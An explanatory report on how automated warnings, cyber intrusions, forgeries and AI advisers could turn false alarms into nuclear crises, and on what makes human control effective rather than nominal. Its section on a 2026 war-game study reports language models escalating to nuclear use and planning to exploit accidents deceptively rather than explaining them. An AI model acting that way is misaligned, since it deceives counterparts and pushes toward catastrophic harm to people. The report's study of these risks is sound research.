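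## How could an automated alarm or a misread signal become a political crisis?

A false alarm becomes a political crisis when one country's precautions frighten another. In the known cases, the escalation stopped early, usually because people waited, asked questions or chose not to respond in kind. Automation could leave them much less time to do so.

### How the spiral works

Political scientists call the process a spiral. Robert Jervis, who studied how governments misjudge one another, described how steps that one side considers defensive can look to the other like preparations for an attack. A spiral that began with a false alarm might run like this:

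1. Software in country A reports a possible attack. A sends bomber crews to their aircraft, as the United States did in June 1980, or drives mobile missiles out of their garrisons.
2. Country B's satellites and listening posts detect the activity.
3. B's analysts or software compare it with a list of signs that A is about to strike. Many of the signs match, because a country that expects to be hit does much the same things as one that plans to hit first.
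4. B raises its own readiness.
5. A detects B's preparations and takes them as confirmation of the original alarm.

The last step is the most damaging because it gives A's officers a second piece of evidence that looks independent of the first. The first alarm was false, but it caused B's missiles to move, and that movement is real. Under NORAD's old procedure, the alarm and the movement together could have produced high confidence in an attack.

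Whether a spiral grows or fades depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose each side answers any increase in the other's readiness with an increase *k* times as large. Then

response in round *n* = first move × *k*ⁿ.

In a simple model of escalation, each side's response is *k* times the size of the other side's last move. If the first move is 10 points on an invented scale and *k* is 0.5, the next three responses are 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and the crisis dies out. If *k* is 1.2, they are 12, 14.4 and 17.3, and the tenth response passes 60. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson used more elaborate equations of this kind to describe arms races.

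Automation shortens each round. If officers need an hour to notice a change, discuss it and respond, ten rounds take ten hours, and leaders can telephone each other in the meantime. If software does the same work in a minute, ten rounds take ten minutes. A written rule also fixes *k* in advance, whereas an officer can set it to zero.

In November 1983, NATO staff practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed this and advised his commander not to raise American readiness in response. A presidential advisory board later concluded that the officers involved had acted on instinct, without good information about Soviet fears. Historians still dispute how frightened the Soviet leaders were, but a rule that answered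 each Soviet alert with an American one would have raised American readiness either way.

Two automated rules can also interact to produce a result that neither designer wanted. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set the price of a biology book based on each other's price. One charged about 1.27 times its competitor's price, and the other charged 0.998 times. Each rule made some commercial sense alone, but together they pushed the price past $23 million before anyone stepped in. No nuclear state is known to have tied its alert level to an automated reading of a rival's. If two did, they would keep their rules secret, so nobody could test beforehand how the rules would interact.

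Above all, speed removes the chance to ask and explain. Only people in country A can discover that the first alarm was a fault, and they may need time to do it. In June 1980 American officers knew within minutes that their displays were wrong, but engineers were still looking for the cause three days later. Even after A finds the fault, B has to hear the explanation and believe it. Software could help by checking whether B's preparations began only after A's own alert, which would make them weak evidence of a planned attack. But a spiral that takes ten minutes could be over before anyone in A reaches the right person in B.

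### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway's north-west coast to study the northern lights. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Norwegian foreign ministry had announced the project a month earlier, but the message never reached the Russian warning crews. According to one Russian account, the notice gave the launch site but not the time, because the time depended on the weather.

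The rocket looked to the Russians like an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Launching a single missile would have made some military sense, because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could blind Russia's radars just before a larger attack.

What happened next is disputed, and Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) presents both the Russian and Western versions. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and automatically passed the alert to President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", the portable terminal that linked him to his commanders. The alert reportedly did not reach the missile crews. Yeltsin announced that he had used the briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with his generals. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, says on a history page that Russia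 almost launched a nuclear attack.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin that day. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. They had reason to, since the war in Chechnya had made the Russian army look weak and the officers who ran the warning system were trying to stop another branch of the forces from taking it over. Podvig adds that the Russian system is not designed to launch in response to one missile, and that standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. He rated the incident's seriousness at 3 out of 10.

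Podvig's view fits the known procedures better than the alarming accounts, some of which use phrases like "we believe" when describing what the generals told Yeltsin. It also weakens the risk model of Barrett and colleagues, because it implies that no leader faced a launch decision in 1995, the model's only case of leaders considering a launch in a calm period.

In both versions, the warning officers soon saw that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, away from Russia. The wider spiral had little chance to start because Norway and the United States did not know they had caused an alarm and did nothing in response. If the Russian missile crews never received the alert, American satellites also had little to detect. Still, the warning computers reported a threat, even though a notice sent weeks earlier should have prepared the radar crews for the launch. Russia's foreign ministry relied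 entirely on people to pass the notice to the radar crews, and someone apparently failed to do so.

### India's accidental missile, March 2022

At 6:43 p.m. on 9 March 2022, Pakistani air defence detected a fast object over India. According to the Pakistani military's account in the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies' *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, it flew 70 to 80 kilometres inside India, turned suddenly towards the border and flew another 124 kilometres into Pakistan at up to three times the speed of sound. It came down near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. At top speed, it would have covered the Pakistani leg in just over two minutes.

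India said nothing publicly for about 48 hours. Pakistan's military described the flight at a news conference on 10 March, and its foreign ministry protested against an unprovoked violation of its airspace. On 11 March the Indian defence ministry said a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused the accidental launch, which it called "deeply regrettable". Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, relayed an Indian press claim that India had told Pakistan soon after the launch, which Pakistan denied. Bloomberg reported that India had not used the hotline between the two armies' commanders.

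*India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) contrasts the delay with a 2005 agreement under which India and Pakistan give each other at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests. But the agreement did not cover this incident, because the missile was reportedly a BrahMos, which is a cruise missile, and nobody can give advance notice of an accident.

India's explanation also changed. An inquiry found that three air force officers had not followed standard procedures, and India dismissed them in August 2022. Pakistan rejected this as inadequate and demanded a joint investigation. The Indian government later told a court that the launch could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

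Gluck (2022) noted in *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan* that Pakistan condemned the launch but did not appear to threaten retaliation publicly. But Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile to strike back and held off because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong.

Luck helped, since relations were fairly calm, the missile carried no warhead, and it hit nothing important. An unnamed Pakistani official told Reuters that this type of missile could carry a nuclear weapon, so identifying it would not have been enough to reassure anyone.

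The missile was real, came from India and landed in Pakistan, so better sensors and more data checks would only have confirmed an attack. Pakistani officers could doubt that it was one only by asking why India would fire a single missile with no warhead at an unimportant place in peacetime. An automated system programmed to strike back after any missile impact would have done so within minutes, about two days before India publicly explained the incident.

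### When a conventional target is also a nuclear one

In both cases, the government that caused the alarm intended no harm. The problem is harder in a war, because the victim may misread the purpose of a deliberate attack.

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes how entanglement creates this problem for the United States, and probably for Russia and China too. An early-warning satellite that watches for nuclear missiles can also help shoot down conventional ones, so an enemy in a conventional war has a good reason to disable it. The victim then loses part of its nuclear warning and cannot be sure whether the enemy intended that.

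James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, describes three ways in which the victim might then escalate:

- **Crisis instability:** it fears that it is about to lose its nuclear weapons and feels pressure to use them first, or to threaten to.
- **Misinterpreted warning:** it takes the attack as the opening move of a nuclear strike.
- **Damage-limitation window:** it expects to lose the sensors and communications that it would need to reduce the harm from a nuclear attack, so it acts while it still has them.

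The second of these does not require a weak arsenal. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) gives the example of the United States, which does not expect Russia to disarm it. If the United States believed during a war that its early-warning system was under attack, it might conclude that Russia wanted to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear launch. In its 2018 policy, the United States explicitly threatened a possible nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on early-warning systems.

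New weapons can draw more nuclear equipment into a conventional war. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives the example of long-range hypersonic gliders, which ground radars would have great difficulty tracking. If the United States deployed conventional ones, Russia and possibly China would rely on early-warning satellites to detect their launch, which would give the United States a new reason to attack those satellites. A country has more to fear from losing its warning system if it relies on acting quickly after a warning, and Acton adds that China appeared to be considering launch on warning.

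Missiles pose the same problem because some, such as China's DF-26, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines American forces destroying nuclear-armed DF-26s that they believe are conventional. Image-recognition software could correctly identify a DF-26 but fail to detect which type of warhead is inside its nose cone.

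The evidence from recent wars is less worrying than the theory. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukrainian drones struck its early-warning radar at Armavir in 2024. On 10 May 2025, during four days of fighting with Pakistan, India struck Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that guards Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees those weapons, but the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place or was planned. A ceasefire followed the same day.

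Neither victim believed it was about to lose its whole deterrent, so these cases test only the milder versions of Acton's argument. Both governments also had people who could consider what else the attacker might have wanted. Acton's simplest remedy depends on this ability, because he wants officers to know that an attack on a shared satellite may have an ordinary military purpose. A program that counted every lost nuclear sensor as a step towards nuclear war would exclude that explanation from the start.

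### Spy, saboteur or broken part?

A missile strike is visible, but a network's operator often cannot tell whether an intruder is a spy or a saboteur, according to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of Sino-American crises. Even if analysts prove that the intruder's program can only copy files, the intruder may be able to install a more destructive one through the same security hole until someone finds and closes it.

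Acton points out that successful spying is alarming in itself. A government usually cannot know whether camouflage has hidden its mobile missiles, but if it finds a spy in its command network, it knows that its defences have failed and may conclude that an attack on its missiles is close.

Malicious software meant for a conventional network may also spread to nuclear systems by accident through a shared connection. Attackers cannot easily test an intrusion on the real target, because it usually stops working once the victim has seen it, so they know less about its side effects than an air force planner knows about a bomb's.

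The victim may then blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that somebody had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, said that his colleagues "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The intruders turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. These were not nuclear systems, but in a crisis the current enemy is the obvious suspect. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to spy on American nuclear networks, so if the United States discovered an intrusion during a confrontation with one of them, another could be responsible. Acton thinks this uncertainty might restrain the response, though he doubts that governments could count on it.

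When a worn-out component fails, an operator who would be blamed for poor maintenance has a reason to suspect hackers, even if no one has hacked the system. Acton adds that a skilled cyberattack may leave no trace, so a worried government can believe it is under attack without any evidence. That suspicion can last for months, whereas a false missile warning is disproved when nothing lands.

In peacetime, this suspicion could lead a government to loosen its own controls. It might remove electronic locks that a hacker could jam, or delegate launch authority to junior officers. Either change would make a later false alarm more dangerous.

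Automated monitoring would speed up the detection of unusual traffic much more than the work of explaining it. If alert levels rose automatically at the first sign of such traffic, a government would be acting when it knew least about the cause.

### Forged messages and influence campaigns

A forger can start a crisis by impersonating someone whom leaders or officers trust, without tampering with a sensor or network. The most serious known example between nuclear-armed states came on 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, when a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. India said that Mukherjee had made no such call, while Pakistani officials insisted that it had come from an Indian foreign ministry number. The American secretary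 of state, Condoleezza Rice, contacted Mukherjee to ask what was going on. Diplomats cleared up the confusion, but who made the call remains uncertain.

In December 2016, a fake news article claimed that Israel had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded with a public nuclear warning, writing on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry called the story fictitious, and the exchange had no known military consequences.

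Forgers have also targeted military personnel. In September 2017, weeks after North Korea's largest nuclear test, people connected with the American forces in South Korea received fake phone and social media messages ordering families and other non-combatants to leave the country. The American command quickly announced that it had sent no such order. If thousands of families had headed for the airports, North Korea could have taken their departure for a classic preparation for war. A false alarm that causes bombers to take off creates the same danger, because the other side sees real military activity.

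In a test during an allied exercise, researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence used fake social media pages and accounts to identify about 150 soldiers, follow some troop movements and persuade some soldiers to disobey instructions. The results became public in 2019. None of the soldiers worked with nuclear weapons. Nuclear crews face closer screening and stricter rules on phones, but their families and the maintenance contractors have ordinary phones.

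Artificial intelligence makes forgeries easier to produce and more convincing. During the fighting in May 2025, an altered video showed Pakistan's military spokesman appearing to admit the loss of two fighter aircraft, and some Indian news outlets repeated the claim. Rumours spread that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, and a forged Pakistani bulletin announced a radiation leak. India denied striking the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. Matt Korda, a nuclear weapons researcher who contributes to the SIPRI Yearbook, said strikes on nuclear-related sites, combined with disinformation from third parties, had risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis.

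No public evidence shows that a forged video has ever changed a nuclear alert. Governments have their own intelligence, and most of the 2025 material was probably aimed at the public. Part of the danger to leaders is indirect, because a public that believes a nuclear strike has happened will demand a response. The danger is more direct when software combines news and social media with sensor data, because a fake report of an explosion could raise the score it gives a doubtful satellite reading.

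Convincing forgeries also make true messages easier to doubt. In 2022 India's admission that it had launched a missile by accident helped end the matter. A leader who receives a call explaining a missile launch must now consider whether the voice is genuine.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders may also receive bad advice from software. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out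 nuclear attack on cities.

The table shows how often each model reached a given level in its 14 appearances. (A game against itself counts as two.)

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
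| All-out strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne's paper reports that in war games between AI models, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side reached tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent, or 20 games out of 21. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling. Press reports differ on what the 95 per cent measures. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* applies it to threats of nuclear strikes, Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* applies it to actual use, and Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* gives both versions. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75 per cent, perhaps because the average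 of the three models' separate rates is 76 per cent.

The figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high, because it seems to count everything from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and Payne's scale ranks threats against cities above that strike. A game in which a model threatened cities but fired nothing could therefore count as nuclear use. Payne records three strategic threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

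All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the simulation's random accidents raised to the maximum.

The simulation created accidents by replacing a model's action with a more violent one, with a probability of 5 to 15 per cent at nuclear levels. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of games. A model could have explained the mistake in its public statement, as India eventually did in 2022, but in several passages that Payne quotes, the models planned to exploit it. Gemini, for example, reasoned that its opponent now overestimated its recklessness, and decided to use that impression to hold territory.

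Nuclear threats rarely made opponents retreat. The other side de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, some of which were only signals. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender.

The rules help explain this. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and territory decided the winner. Threats against cities reached their full value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. Some instructions also encouraged escalation, including one scenario's warning that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". A model that escalated in these games was often playing them well, so the results are weak evidence of how readily it would recommend nuclear use without such rewards.

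No state is known to let language models make nuclear decisions, and Payne writes that "no one proposes" it. His games are therefore poor evidence about the chance of a nuclear launch, but they are more relevant to the use of models for advice. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 that American military planners were using Claude daily alongside Maven, a military data system, though for conventional operations.

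GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline, which is the most important finding for the use of models as advisers. In games without a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached tactical use every time and won 75 per cent of its games. A president who has to decide before missiles land also faces a deadline. A model that gave cautious advice in tests without one might give different advice then, and the president would have no time to find out why. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario.

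The models also misread each other. In one game, Claude was well ahead with one turn left and concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it had not carried out a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. Gemini twice predicted restraint just before GPT-5.2's final attack, once after noting that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide a real strike. An adviser that correctly describes a danger but then predicts restraint could mislead a leader more than one that misses the danger, because its analysis would look thorough.

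Payne ran 21 games with models that have since been replaced, and no people played the same games for comparison. He cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That supports his concern, but advising also differs from playing. Payne told his models to lead a country and choose what to do, whereas a staff officer would be more likely to ask for a list of options. The games don't show whether that list would include concessions.

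## Does keeping a person in the decision prevent these failures?

Nearly everyone who writes about automation in nuclear forces wants a person to make the final decision. That would prevent a machine from launching weapons by itself, but most of the failures described so far would reach the person as a convincing warning or a short list of options. Whether that person would notice anything wrong depends on what else they know, how much time they have and what happens to people who refuse.

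### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer who reported the satellite alarm of September 1983 as false. He explained why years later in interviews, including with the Washington Post (1999) and the BBC (2013). He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. The alert had supposedly passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, which he found hard to believe in the conditions that night. Another group of operators told him they had registered no missiles.

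None of this established whether the alert was real. The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating, and Petrov said his instructions were to rely on the computer rather than the other operators. He later put the odds at 50-50 and said he had never been sure.

Petrov argued that a real attack would involve more than five missiles. An engineer could have turned that argument into a rule setting a minimum size for an attack, but neither the rule nor the argument would have exposed the false alarm of November 1979, when American screens showed an all-out attack. Petrov also distrusted the software itself, and it is much harder to write a rule for that.

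Luck mattered too, because much depended on the background of the officer on duty. Petrov had trained as an engineer, and he told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. He believed that another officer on that shift would have reported an attack. Such a report would not necessarily have led to war, because Petrov's superiors could still have doubted it.

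Petrov and the American duty officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 all worked several steps before the launch decision. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), people in the loop have in practice verified and analysed information from command systems and dealt with faults, as well as deciding on a launch. A government could hand the checking to software, leave the president's authority unchanged and truthfully say that a human still decides on nuclear use, even though it had removed the people who stopped the known false alarms.

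### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead someone to act on a wrong alert, or to do nothing because no alert came. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, point out that either error can distort a nuclear decision even when the AI works as intended.

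Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both errors in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city-dwellers. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

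In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and said it had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. They randomly varied these descriptions and whether the advice was right.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The table shows how the estimated chance of switching after AI advice varied with participants' background in the subject.

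| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak, in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as reading about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience, such as programming | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to see what a technology can do but not where it fails. This suggests that a short introductory AI course for nuclear officers could do more harm than good.

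However, switching shows reliance, which is not always a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing may do better by following a well-tested adviser. The effects were also modest. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which looking carefully at the aircraft was enough to find the right answer.

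| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice from the AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct advice from the AI | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful for judging automation bias because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for differences such as practice scores. The two rows above it appear to use all the easier rounds with AI advice. If so, the figures of about 45 per cent overstate algorithm aversion, because they include people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch.

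The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had completed its testing as when told that it had not, whereas this information made almost no difference to the young members of the public. This result is encouraging, but its cause is uncertain because the cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, and differed from them in more than training. The cadets were not yet officers, and the experiment could not show whether they would miss a threat that the AI had failed to report.

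As a machine becomes more reliable, its remaining mistakes can become harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Petrov doubted a satellite system that had been in service for about a year. An officer whose system had been right for 20 years would have less reason to doubt it and less practice at doing so.

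### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, to which a practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's electronic identification signal should have marked it as friendly, but the battery did not receive it. According to the British defence ministry's 2004 accident report, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado. The investigators noted that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. They also thought the software would probably have reclassified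 the aircraft if the crew had waited.

On 2 April another battery shot down an American Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the software reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes an officer ordering the launchers to be made ready, apparently without intending to fire yet. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready, although no one had ordered it to shoot.

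A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare misclassification would eventually get a friendly aircraft shot down. The same problem arises in nuclear warning, where harmless events vastly outnumber attacks.

A Patriot battery that waits too long may not survive, while a nuclear power with submarines at sea can still retaliate after an attack. The shootings are therefore a better guide to how a warning crew might behave under a deadline than to what a president would do.

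### Approving without deciding

Official language rarely distinguishes nominal from effective human control. Control is nominal if a person must approve an action but has no practical chance of reaching a different decision. It is effective if the person can find out that the machine is wrong and stop the action.

A person can lose effective control of a decision when an algorithm prepares the options. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that leaders with little time could receive a menu of strikes devised by algorithms. The algorithms would then influence the choice, even if the leader were free to pick any strike on the menu.

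*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) tested this with 2,957 American adults. They read about a war with Iran that the United States expected to win on the ground, and chose between continuing it and ending it sooner with a nuclear strike. One group considered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, the other a strike that would kill 2 million. Later, everyone chose again with both strikes available. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) reports that people who had first rejected a strike often switched to the less deadly one, which looked moderate compared with killing 2 million people.

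Participants always saw the three-way choice second, so some may have changed their answers only because they were asked to reconsider. The scenario was also a conventional war, not a missile warning. Even so, software that ranked strikes by expected deaths could produce the same comparison without anyone intending it.

Leaving an option off a list can also affect what people choose. In an experiment by the political scientist Sharon Weiner, also described by Scientific American, more people declined to launch when the list included "don't launch" than when it contained only strikes, though they were free to refuse in both cases. Weiner concludes that some of those who picked the least deadly strike would have preferred not to launch, but did not think to ask.

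A computer's summary can take away an officer's control over the decision by hiding uncertainty. If software reports a missile whenever its score passes 0.7, the officer sees the same warning for a score of 0.71 as for 0.99. Showing the score would help only if it were reliable, and Petrov's computer gave its highest rating to a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds. An officer also needs the separate sensor results and a record of the system's past failures.

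In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command, quoted by Kimball, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped to interpret vast streams of data. His statement does not mean that AI assesses nuclear warnings. But the more of the data software interprets, the less of it people see in raw form. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, because a real crisis may leave no time to ask whether it was used.

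Speed can also make approval a formality. Kahn and colleagues cite an American army corps that used Maven, the military's AI targeting system, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. These were conventional targets, and much of the saved labour was probably routine. Still, if 20 people approve as many targets as 2,000 once did, each person has far less time to examine each target. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much once people have to rely on AI just to keep up.

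### A fifteen-minute attack

Blair's reconstruction of the American launch process allows a rough estimate of how much time a president would have. The right-hand column shows a hypothetical case in which a missile launched from a submarine near the coast arrives after 15 minutes. It uses Blair's time for every step except briefing and deliberation, which get the remaining time.

| Step | Long-range missile: minutes after launch | Submarine missile: minutes after launch |
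|---|---|---|
| Detection and first assessment | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Briefing and deliberation | 4–17 | 4–5 |
| Order and transmission | 17–20 | 5–8 |
| Crews check the order and unlock the missiles | 20–22 | 8–10 |
| Missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | 10–15 |
| First warheads explode | 27–30 | 15 |

Halving the flight time cuts the time for briefing and deliberation from 13 minutes to one. In that minute, a president could hear a one-sentence summary and say yes or no. Even the three and a quarter minutes in Barrett and colleagues' model would be too short for a proper briefing.

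Automation could recover some of this time. If software shortened the first assessment and the transmission of the order by two minutes each, the president would have five minutes instead of one. The risks differ because faster transmission only delivers a human order sooner, while a faster assessment takes two minutes from the warning officers, who are most likely to recognise a fault.

The president could also reject the deadline, because the submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack. Waiting for proof would risk the silos, the bombers on the ground and perhaps the president's life, but the president would no longer have to judge a sensor reading within a minute.

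### The case against relying on people

People can also cause a disaster by rejecting or misreading correct information from a machine. On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this. The Navy's own investigation gave a slightly different account, finding that the system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. It suggested that stress had distorted how they read the data.

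Simulations of a president's decision are not reassuring either. Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher in Hamburg, built *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality exercise in which participants play the president during a reported missile attack. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, participants have 15 minutes to respond and can choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security says the participants were students and Washington policy professionals.

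Kütt said that most participants chose to escalate and very few decided not to respond, according to a Guardian report reproduced in ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*. Weiner added that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. None of them had a president's experience or responsibility, and nobody would die if they chose badly. But they had 15 minutes to decide, which is longer than the 13 minutes or one minute in Blair's sequence.

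Fatigue and boredom are problems too. Guards at Y-12 had stopped taking their alarms seriously, and airmen at Minot had skipped checks they had done many times before. Software does not get tired or bored, so it can compare every warning message with the underlying sensor data, as NORAD's programs did after 1980, without becoming less careful. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to respond, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

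These are good arguments for automating checks, transmission and routine monitoring. They are much weaker arguments for removing people from the judgement that an attack is under way, because the machine would need to be better than people at a task for which no real examples exist. Engineers could test how well a machine did the *Vincennes* crew's job of identifying an airliner, because airliners flew through the area every day, but they have no real nuclear attacks to use for a similar test.

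### When does a person make the system safer?

Saltini and Pan suggest judging the whole system by its chance of an accidental launch, instead of assuming that a person makes it safe. Engineers would start with an error, such as false threat data, and estimate the chance that each safeguard would fail to stop it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that false data enter a warning system once a year and automatic checks stop 99 per cent of them. The officers then face one convincing false warning per century on average. If they can see the sensor data themselves and reject 95 per cent of such warnings, one gets past them every 2,000 years. If they see only the software's summary and reject half, one gets past them every 200 years. A person is involved in the decision in both cases, but false warnings get through ten times as often when the officers see only the summary.

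Saltini and Pan mention one possible safety target, which is to keep the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million a year. To meet it in this example, the officers and everyone after them could together fail no more than once in 100,000 convincing false warnings. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 realistic drills without a failure. No government could do this, so a claim that human control meets such a target would rest mostly on assumptions.

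A person helps most when the situation is unfamiliar, when they have information the machine did not process, and when the decision can wait. Automation does best at narrow, frequent tasks, because engineers can measure and correct its mistakes. In nuclear warning, software is well suited to sorting thousands of heat sources a month, but not to deciding whether a rival would really attack today, with these missiles and for this reason.

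A country with a secure second-strike capability can tolerate a good deal of algorithm aversion in its warning officers, because it can still retaliate if they wrongly dismiss a real attack. A country with only a few vulnerable missiles could lose its ability to retaliate if its officers made the same mistake. Human caution is therefore less attractive to such governments, although they may need it most.

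### What effective control would require

The officer needs at least one source of information that has not passed through the software they are judging, as American officers had in November 1979. A second display fed by the same software would repeat its mistakes. The Arms Control Association also proposes keeping early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise a launch, with a person carrying information between them. This would stop a warning from turning directly into an order, but that person could question the warning only if they had independent information to compare it with.

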